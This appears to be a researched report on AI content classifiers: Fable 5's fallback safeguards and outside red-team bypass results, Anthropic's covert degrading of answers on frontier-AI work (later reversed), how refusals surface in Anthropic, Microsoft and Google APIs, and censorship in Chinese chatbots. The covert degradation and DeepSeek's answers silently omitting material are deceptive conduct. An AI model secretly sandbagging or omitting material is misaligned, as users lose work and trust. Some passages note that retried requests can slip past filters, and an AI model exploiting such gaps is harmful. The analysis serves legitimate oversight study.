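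However, some flags may have come very late. The average would still be 27 if the system had flagged 390 attempts at turn 15 and the other 17 only at turn 300. Anthropic hasn't published the spread, which would show how often the model got close to a finished exploit.

Fable's preparation can also help Opus 4.8, which continues the same conversation in the apps and can read whatever Fable has already worked out about the flaw. Anthropic concludes that Fable is no more helpful for hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fire consistently on the company's hacking tests, but it reports no ExploitBench score for the two models working in sequence. Fable's work may help Opus little, since Opus has its own safeguards and may lack the skill to finish the job. Testing Opus after 27 turns of Fable's work would show how much it helps.

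### Attacks on the hacking safeguard

Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to be perfect. It expected them to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The card gives results from several groups of outside testers:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, later some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
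| Public rewards programme | About 100,000 attempts | No universal bypass, two bypasses for specific tasks |
| Private rewards programme | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | At least ten days | One browser exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal bypass |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No bypass on a ransomware task |

Another company, ALICE, completed none of its tasks but found that the classifiers treated borderline requests inconsistently.

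Much of this testing, by the public programme and Trajectory Labs, was on Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards, rather than on Fable itself. Anthropic's launch post cites over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal bypass, and by the card's estimate the public programme accounted for about that many. Each model needs its own probe, so those hours are good but indirect evidence about Fable. Participants also had no access to the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks.

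An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known bypasses on single requests for help with hacking, and Fable complied with none. UK AISI got answers to single questions in a few hours by developing its own bypass. Resistance to published bypasses is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. UK AISI's results were interim, and it warned against comparing Fable with other systems by how long the results took.

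Anthropic's internal test allows a better comparison between models. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The tasks were simple and every model faced the same attacker, so most of the difference probably comes from the new safeguards.

### A bypass that took the model offline

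On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody.

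Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Anthropic classed the incident as minor because the bypass got only as far as what the company calls the safety margin. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary therefore gains access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, which meant more false positives.

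The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so the classifier probably added little security. It also interrupts programmers by flagging harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

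### Nearly all of biology, then less of it

Anthropic estimated at launch that fallbacks would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like the earlier averages, this one combines very different rates for different users. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and hacking. A biology student might hardly ever get an answer from Fable, even though programmers and lawyers could use it all week without seeing a switch.

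Anthropic made the block this broad on purpose. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried that well-funded groups could present dangerous work as ordinary research, which is easy to do in medicine because legitimate research can also involve toxins. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from components of snake venom.

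In August, the company replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly go to Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

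Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't say how many harmful requests the classifier misses, before or after the change, and that number can't be calculated from the 85% reduction. If 1,000 requests used to fall back and two of them were dangerous, 150 would fall back now. The reduction would be 85% whether the two dangerous requests were among those 150 or among the 850 that now reach Fable.

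The classifier may have become better at distinguishing harmless from dangerous biology, more lenient, or some of both. The detailed rewriting makes the first explanation plausible. Much better evidence would be the share of harmful requests it flagged before and after the change, measured on the same set. Anthropic published figures from before and after an earlier retraining, in 2025.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

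The launch post described fallbacks for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It didn't mention frontier AI development, which Anthropic handled differently and described only in the 319-page system card. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable still answered requests for help with work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but the system was designed to make those answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

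Anthropic had different reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. In the card, it says it is concerned about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifiers were meant to enforce that ban against the developers most willing to ignore it.

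*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's technical explanation for hiding when the safeguard was active. When a block is visible, people can test rewordings until one gets through, so the classifier has to be robust, which takes time to develop. If nobody can tell when the safeguard is active, it can have a much narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly and with very few false positives.

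This argument is coherent, but it is based only on the number of mistakes, not on how much harm each one does. A researcher who receives a visible fallback knows to use another tool, while one who receives a deliberately poor answer may blame the idea or the code and lose days. That researcher also can't report the error, although Anthropic relies on such reports to improve its other classifiers. Because nobody could tell which answers the system had weakened, anyone working on AI had reason to distrust every disappointing answer.

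Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote that it was appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov complained that customers were paying premium prices for degraded output. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

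Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hold back scientists who develop AI to study diseases such as cancer.

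Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would receive a reason. Anthropic warned that the change might produce more false positives, which fits its original explanation. By 11 June it had also rewritten the description in the system card and recorded the change in the card's log.

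The reversal addressed the secrecy, but the restriction still applies to a narrow set of tasks, including the design of AI chips and of systems that spread training across many machines. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Howard's objection is harder to resolve, because Anthropic's case depends on its safeguards being better than its rivals', and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

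### What a benchmark measures when two models answer

Even visible fallbacks confused professional model testers. Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and published two scores. Fable scored 93.18%, the second-highest result on Vals AI's list, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked. When Vals AI counted every block as a wrong answer, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

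If both scores come from the same answers, the 37.62-point gap is the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Opus therefore gave about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score. If Opus was right as often as Fable, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the questions, and Fable answered about 93% of the rest correctly.

The higher score measures two models together, but it is useful to someone choosing an app because it reflects the answers they will get. The lower score reflects what an API customer without a fallback would have got in June. It is a poor measure of how much science Fable knows, since it mostly depends on how many questions the classifiers blocked. Anthropic can change that number without changing the model, as it presumably did with the August rewrite.

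The scoring method mattered less on broader tests. Fable's score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, because few of the index's questions concern blocked subjects. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in the company's own index, and included Opus's answers in the published score.

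Evaluators can also leave out the affected tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, did this after Fable refused about 35% of them. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Excluding tasks this way is the fairest way to compare the models themselves, but it doesn't measure how good Fable is at the subjects its classifiers block. Only results for Mythos 5 could show that, and outside evaluators couldn't get access to it.

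### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the hacking safeguard with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same two stages but a more permissive policy. All users may now look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers often have access only to that form. The new policy probably allows some of what the June bypass obtained.

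Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 interrupts defensive coding much less than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than the newer Opus 5. A language model labeled which sessions in this test were purely defensive, so the result also depends on the accuracy of those labels. The classifiers reached the maximum recall on a set of harmful examples, which is reassuring but means the set is now too easy to reveal further improvement. The ExploitBench results no longer include the number of flagged attempts or the average turn, the two most useful figures from June.

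Outside testers again found no universal bypass. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it got one with a weaker model's help. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline. Anthropic's internal attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, so the more permissive policy doesn't seem to have made the safeguard easier to defeat.

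Flagged hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 is available and now handles the fallbacks for biology and AI development. The Firefox test suggests why:

| Model | Attempts that produced a working exploit |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% |

Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards the public versions have. Even so, sending hacking requests to Opus 5 would mean using a much more capable fallback model. As its cheaper models improve, Anthropic has to either keep an old one as the fallback or rely more on the fallback model's own safeguards. If it keeps the old one, each new version of Fable widens the gap between it and the model that wrongly flagged users get.

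Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same division. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, both recently expanded. In an exercise in the models' system card, graders estimated how long participants' work would have taken without AI. They estimated 15 working days for work done with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). By that measure, biologists are still at a considerable disadvantage when they can't use the stronger model. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

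## Cut-off responses on developer platforms

In Anthropic's own apps, a user whose request triggers one of Fable's classifiers sees a notice. Software built on the API receives a few fields of data instead, and has to detect them and determine what to show the customer. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all send such signals in different forms, and software that misses them can present an incomplete answer as complete.

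An API reply includes a status code, where 200 means the request worked and 400 means the service rejected it. If the request worked, another field gives the reason the model stopped writing, which is normally that it had finished or had reached a length limit. Anthropic calls this field the stop reason, and the other two companies call it the finish reason.

### Anthropic's blocks look like successes

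When a classifier stops a response, Anthropic's API returns status 200 with the stop reason "refusal". If the classifier stops it before the model has written anything, the reply contains no text. If the classifier stops it partway through, the reply contains the partial text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat this text as incomplete and discard it.

That advice is awkward to follow when a response is streamed. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason is empty when the stream opens, and its value arrives only in a later message. By then, an app that displays text as it arrives has already shown the part it should discard, so it has to remove that text or add a warning.

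The reply also gives a category for the block: hacking, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other breaches of the usage policy. The category can be empty if the block fits none of these. The reply also includes a one-sentence explanation, which Anthropic advises developers to display but not to have their software interpret, because the wording may change. As recently as May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* described a reply with neither a category nor an explanation, so developers could see that a classifier had intervened but not what subject was involved.

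Knowing the category of a block helps developers choose a remedy. Another Claude model will usually answer a request that the hacking classifier blocked. A block for extracting reasoning has no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt. The cause is often innocent, such as a template that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer. The customer never sees that template and can't fix the problem by rewording the question.

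A blocked question can cause later requests to fail if it stays in the conversation history, because the developer's software resends the earlier messages with each new request and the classifier checks them again. If a student asks a chemistry tutor ten harmless questions, then one that triggers a block, then one about how to lay out a lab report, the last question is likely to fail too. Removing only the flagged turn would keep the ten harmless exchanges. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history, which is simple and reliable but leaves the tutor with no record of the lesson.

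### Microsoft's two ways of streaming

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, checks prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error with status 400, while a blocked response has status 200 and the finish reason "content_filter". If the developer didn't request streaming, a blocked response usually contains no text, though a long one may occasionally contain part of the answer.

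Microsoft's *Content streaming* compares two modes for filtering streamed responses, the same choice developers get on Amazon's cloud. The default mode checks each chunk of text before releasing it. The asynchronous mode sends text immediately and, if a later check finds a violation, sends a flag and ends the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the flag will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden content. Microsoft at first limited the asynchronous mode to approved customers, but now any customer can use it.

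In asynchronous mode, check results arrive as separate messages without text. Each message gives the range of characters it covers and how far the checking has got, so an app can track which words on the screen have passed. In Microsoft's sample response to a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the words stream out as normal. Then a message arrives covering characters 65 to 1,056, followed by a flag for protected text. Microsoft recommends that developers remove such text themselves. It also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, might not cover text flagged late.

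The default mode can make an app feel slow. Gavro (2023), in *Azure OpenAI stream with functions doesn't work*, timed a stream in which 262 lines arrived together about four seconds after the first two. A Microsoft employee replied that content filtering can have this effect, especially in Asian languages. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, suggests switching to the asynchronous filter, a fix some users have reported. This switch also changes what the app's users may see.

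The choice can also affect other features. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, doesn't support masking sensitive information, such as personal details, in its asynchronous mode.

### One answer under both filters

In this example, a model writes a 600-word answer at 20 words per second, and the forbidden passage begins at word 400. Each word takes up six characters, including the space. The default filter checks 60 words at a time and takes 0.3 seconds per check. These figures are invented, except for the 1,000-character limit, which comes from Microsoft.

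Under the default filter, the first six chunks pass and the user receives 360 words. The seventh chunk covers words 361 to 420 and includes the first 21 words of the forbidden passage. The filter blocks the whole chunk, so the user also loses the 39 harmless words before the passage.

Under the asynchronous filter, the text never pauses. A thousand characters is about 167 words, so the flag may not arrive until word 566.

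A developer can also check the complete answer before showing any of it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a software library that does this by default.

| | Complete answer checked first | Default filter, 60 words at a time | Asynchronous filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first words | No text appears | 3.3 seconds | Almost none |
| Time of the stop | 30.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds | Up to 28.3 seconds |
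| Words on the screen | 0 | 360 | Up to 566 |
| Forbidden words on the screen | 0 | 0 | Up to 167 |
| Words the user has read | 0 | About 72 | Up to about 113 |

The last row uses an assumed reading speed of about four words per second, much slower than this model writes. When the asynchronous flag arrives, someone reading from the top is still nearly 290 words away from the forbidden passage. If the app removes the passage at once, that person may never see it. Removal doesn't help if the reader skips ahead or copies the text, or if a program saves each word as it arrives. It also helps less with slower models. If a model wrote four words per second, the user would read each forbidden word as it appeared.

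The default filter's delay is also less of a problem for people reading the answer than its reputation suggests. After the first 3.3 seconds, a new chunk arrives every three seconds and takes 15 seconds to read, so the user never has to wait again. The delay would matter more in an app that reads answers aloud or a programming tool that has to act on them.

Both filters could do worse than they do in this example. The default filter may not recognise the passage from only twenty-one words, in which case it would release them and stop the stream one chunk later. If the passage began after word 433, the model could finish the answer before the asynchronous flag was due. The user would then have the complete text, and the flag would only be useful to an app that can remove text it has already shown.

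Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as customer chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools and writing assistants. That seems sensible as long as the developer builds the removal step. Without it, the asynchronous filter mainly limits how long a forbidden passage can run.

### Google's adjustable filters

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API, lists five categories of filter that developers can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and prompts designed to get past the filters. For each one, the developer can block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low, or can leave the filter off. Off is the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers them safe enough for most uses. An app that keeps this default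 depends on the model's training and on a few filters that nobody can switch off, including those for content that endangers children.

These thresholds are based on how likely content is to be unsafe, while Microsoft's are based on how severe it is. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, although the second describes something worse. A filter that blocks only high probabilities could then block the first and allow the second. "Medium" therefore means different things on the two services, and a developer who moves an app from one to the other can't just copy the settings.

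Even within Google, the blocking rule depends on which platform and interface the developer uses. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google's cloud platform, describes separate scores for probability and severity. By default, requests through the API there use both scores and trigger a block if either reaches the threshold. Settings made in the cloud console use only the probability score.

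The cloud version also gives the most detailed finish reasons of the three companies:

| Finish reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| STOP | The model finished normally |
| MAX_TOKENS | The answer reached its length limit |
| SAFETY | An adjustable filter blocked the answer |
| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | A fixed filter found banned material, usually child sexual abuse material |
| SPII | A fixed filter found sensitive personal information |
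| RECITATION | The answer may have repeated existing source material |

When a filter blocks a response, it empties the field that would hold the text. In Google's sample of a blocked reply, the developer gets scores for each category, including 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, but can't see the text that was scored. This keeps the blocked text out of the developer's records, though it also makes a false positive hard to recognise.

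In the current Gemini API, a blocked request instead fails with status 400 and an error code such as "safety", whether the problem was in the prompt or the answer. In a stream, the error arrives as a separate event. The guide says the API won't return the blocked content, but it gives no limit, such as Microsoft's 1,000 characters, for how late a streaming error can come after a violation.

### Half an answer in the database

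Suppose an insurer has a model summarise 10,000 accident reports overnight, and a filter stops 50 of them because the injuries are described too vividly. On the Gemini API, the log shows 50 errors. On Azure, without streaming, it shows 10,000 replies with status 200, about 50 of them empty. In Anthropic's service for large batches, all 10,000 results are labelled "succeeded", and only software that checks the stop reason can detect the 50 blocks.

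Partial summaries are harder to spot than empty ones, because a summary that stops after three paragraphs can look like a complete short one. Cutoffs in strictly formatted data are usually easy to detect, since a list with no closing bracket makes the next program fail, but ordinary prose has no such check. A violence filter is also most likely to block or cut off summaries of the worst accidents, so an insurer that counts serious injuries from the summaries would get too low a number.

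Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates misses refusals, and advises developers to count them separately. However, one of its own code samples doesn't distinguish a refusal from a normal ending. The sample assembles a long answer from several requests. It requests a continuation whenever a piece reaches the length limit, and returns everything collected so far when a piece ends for any other reason, including a refusal. If a classifier blocked the third piece, the function would return the first two as if they were the complete answer.

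Software that uses agents can miss a block in more places. An agent may pass parts of a task to other agents, and each of those calls can be refused. If one of four research agents returns nothing, the agent in charge may write its report using only the results from the other three. In the service where Anthropic runs agents for its customers, a blocked turn can carry the stop reason for a normal ending, and the separate field for refusal details may be empty. Anthropic tells developers to check both fields.

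Two reports suggest that even a careful developer can't always tell what cut an answer short. Yoshioka (2025) asked Microsoft's forum about harmless requests that ended as "incomplete" with an apology, although the content filters were off. A moderator thought that the model itself had probably refused. Eley (2024) reported trouble with a custom filter in asynchronous mode, and a volunteer moderator suggested that the filter might be ending the stream too early. Each is a single report without a confirmed cause.

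Automatic retries can make things worse. Many programs resend a request that fails, which is sensible when a server is busy. After a block on Anthropic's API, however, the same model will usually refuse again, and each attempt counts against the developer's request limit. Under an asynchronous filter, each retry can also put another 167 forbidden words on the screen, and because a model's wording varies, one of the new versions may get past the filter. Another common fix is to ask the model to continue from where it stopped. This works when an answer ran out of space, but after a block the program is asking for the rest of the forbidden passage.

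### What developers can and can't decide

Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and category itself, and its developer guides describe no threshold that developers can adjust. When a response is cut off, developers decide whether to show a message, drop the turn or try another model. Microsoft lets developers set the severity threshold for each category, separately for prompts and responses, and choose how streams behave, but they need its approval to switch the filters off. Google lets them leave every adjustable filter off without approval.

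More choice also gives developers more ways to get the settings wrong. On Azure, a threshold of "low" is the strictest, because it flags everything from low severity upwards. But in its overview of these controls, Microsoft labels that setting "least restrictive" and the most lenient one "most restrictive", which looks like a mistake. A developer who trusted the labels could pick the weakest filter for an app meant for children.

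Filters can also change after a model is released. Google says it doesn't update the adjustable filters on its cloud platform for a model it has already released, so an app that passes its tests should be filtered the same way until the developer changes models. Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier two months after launch. The change helped biologists, but it also meant that an app could behave differently even if its code and model stayed the same.

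If Microsoft Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered with status 200. Developers could easily overlook this, because the only sign is an error message in the field that normally holds the filter's results. Microsoft could instead stop every answer during an outage, but many businesses would find that intolerable. A filter's recall in tests doesn't account for the time when it isn't running, and developers can identify the unfiltered answers only if their software checks for the error message.

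## Answers withdrawn in Chinese chatbots

Microsoft advises developers to remove text that its asynchronous filter flags after it has been displayed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built this step into its own chatbot, and many people saw it happen when the app topped download charts in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began typing out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The app did the same with questions about the treatment of the Uyghur minority. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, received an explanation of Taiwan's disputed status that disappeared within seconds.

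### How the text disappears

A separate system must have checked the answer while the user was already reading it, and the app must have removed the text on that system's signal. A model can't erase tokens it has already sent, and a filter that checked text before releasing it would have left nothing to delete.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues confirmed this in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) by recording the data that five services sent to a browser. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test five times. DeepSeek's server normally ends an answer with the finish reason "stop", but for a withdrawn answer it sent "content_filter", and the stock message replaced the text. The withdrawn answers were on average almost as long as complete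 ones, so the signal often came when the model had nearly finished.

Other services hid answers differently. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, stopped partway through an answer and added an apology that looked like part of it. Baidu's chatbot sent the complete answer to the browser, which sometimes displayed only a word or two.

All five services could also block a question before the model wrote anything, and three of them could block after a web search.

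| Service | Blocked at least once, English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 of 80 | 61 | 66 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Question (89%) |

The study counted only blocks from outside the model. Doubao's model may avoid these subjects by itself, so its low numbers don't show that it is the most open service.

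Blocks on questions were very consistent across the five runs, as one would expect from a fixed rule such as a keyword list. Blocks on answers varied much more. Counting each service separately, 349 questions led to a blocked answer at least once, but only 29 did so every time. The model words its answer differently in each run, so a forbidden phrase may appear in one version and not in another. This would also explain why DeepSeek withdrew its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in each language, since any correct answer has to include Xi Jinping's name.

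DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao blocked the same questions at the first stage in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English, so they probably keep separate rules for each language. DeepSeek delivered 22% of its answers when it searched the web and 88% when it didn't. Search results may introduce names and events that the model would otherwise leave out, though the questions that prompt a search may also be more sensitive.

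### Suppression in the model and in the service

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them without the company's servers. This bypasses the service's filters, so any suppression that remains must come from the model's training. If an answer disappears only in the app, the service removed it. API results are harder to interpret, because a company can filter requests there too.

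Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in smaller models distilled from R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites evidence that R1's political suppression carries over to its distilled versions, which points to training as one cause. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's refusals, compares R1 with models such as OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama. It calls a refusal "global" if all of them refuse, as they might when asked to help cause harm, and "local" if only R1 does.

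*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full R1 through DeepSeek's official API and found few outright refusals. But the model's reasoning often included sensitive material that its final answer omitted, so a user who saw only the answer couldn't tell that anything was missing. These omissions were especially common when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. The model's training is the more likely cause, because a filter that can only block or delete text couldn't have written a fluent answer around the missing material.

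Some APIs also block requests outright. In the *Bilingual Bias* tests on Taiwan's sovereignty, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned status 400 errors on sensitive prompts. Ablove and colleagues had seen Qwen's website reject questions with the same code a year earlier. Such errors suggest the server rejected the prompt before it reached the model. The *Bilingual Bias* study used only cloud APIs, so it can't show what Qwen3 Max would have answered without the filter.

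These differences make any single censorship rate hard to interpret. R1 refused or deflected about 85% of politically sensitive prompts, according to an East Asia Forum article summarised in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). That figure and the low refusal rate on the API could both be right if most of the 85% were deflections.

### The same message in November 2026

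DeepSeek was still withdrawing text almost two years later. On 17 November 2026, a Spanish research group asked it in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. According to AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), the app displayed the model's reasoning. The model had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise an official campaign against "extreme feminism". The app then replaced all of this with the usual apology. The model had not refused the question, so it was the service that withheld the answer.

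That night, the group put six questions to nine models, four of them Chinese, and saw text disappear twice. This is good evidence that the mechanism still exists, but it gives little indication of how often users encounter it.

Larger tests suggest that the models' own answers are now a bigger issue than the deletion of text. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the results. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes similar results from three Chinese chatbots, which recited government rhetoric in Chinese even to test accounts set to New York.

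### The numbers in the rules

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security. They also provide for a security assessment. According to SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European organisations, a technical document called TC260-003 sets the standard for that assessment.

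*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

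A national standard based on this document, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number is GB/T 45654.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Same |
| Questions for testing generated content | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Same |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Same |
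| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with at most 5% refused | Same |
| Repeated forbidden input | Measures such as suspension after three in a row or five in a day | The company sets and announces a limit |

The 2024 document recommends sizes for the keyword list and question banks but requires the three pass rates. The 2025 standard keeps only the 90% rate in its main text. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the Chinese original, SAMR and SAC's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), also labels that appendix informative. The "T" in GB/T marks the whole standard as recommended. But regulators use the standard when they register and test services, so a company would take a risk by ignoring the appendix. A note in the English translation expresses doubt about how enforceable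 the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

The minimum numbers of keywords per risk add up to only a quarter of the list. TC260 recommends 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values and 100 for each of the nine forms of discrimination:

8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500

Companies choose how to distribute the other 7,500. Both documents also require them to screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means.

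Neither document mentions withdrawing text from the screen. But both define the model's output as text before any other processing, so the 90% rate applies before any filter on answers. This helps to explain why Chinese services suppress answers through both training and filters. Training has to get the model to 90%, and a company worried about the remaining 10% also needs a filter. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard requires a built-in module that checks answers against keywords, though people who download open weights can run them without the module.

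### What the pass rates measure

The 95% is a minimum recall for forbidden questions, and the 5% is a maximum false positive rate for permitted ones. In China, state bodies set these numbers, although Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. Companies elsewhere choose their own. For example, Anthropic decided how many extra refusals its first classifiers could cause, and OpenAI chose the recall it wanted from its biology topic classifier.

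The required rates don't determine how hard the test is, because each company writes its own question banks. A company with easy questions can pass with a weak model. Under the 2024 document, a company may also carry out its own assessment, which senior managers have to sign. Chance also affects the result, because the test needs only 300 questions from each bank. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would fail such a test about 43% of the time, while one that refuses 93% would pass about 10% of the time. A company that wants to be sure of passing therefore has to aim well above 95%, which probably means refusing more permitted questions too.

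The 5% limit is meant to prevent this. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by refusing everything about China. "Who is the leader of China?" would seem to belong among these questions, yet DeepSeek usually withdrew its answer. The test measures refusals by the model, and neither document makes clear whether a deletion by the service would count as one.

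The 2024 rule on repeated input could also catch people with an innocent interest in politics. If a historian asked 40 permitted questions a day and the screening wrongly flagged 5% of them at random, the historian would reach five flags on about one day in 20. The newer standard lets companies choose a looser limit.

### What the regulators want, and what critics say

Chinese officials present these rules as a condition for the industry's growth. The 2025 standard says that generative AI has brought convenience but also many new security risks, so a common baseline is urgently needed. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*, by 王, 郝 and colleagues for the state-run China Internet Network Information Center, credits the Interim Measures and related policies with laying a foundation for "healthy and orderly" development. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the government research institute CAICT, argues that the industry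 can grow sustainably only if it builds safety in. Many of the listed risks, including privacy violations, discrimination and terrorist propaganda, would be uncontroversial in other countries. TC260 also tells companies to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, though neither is among the 31 risks the tests cover.

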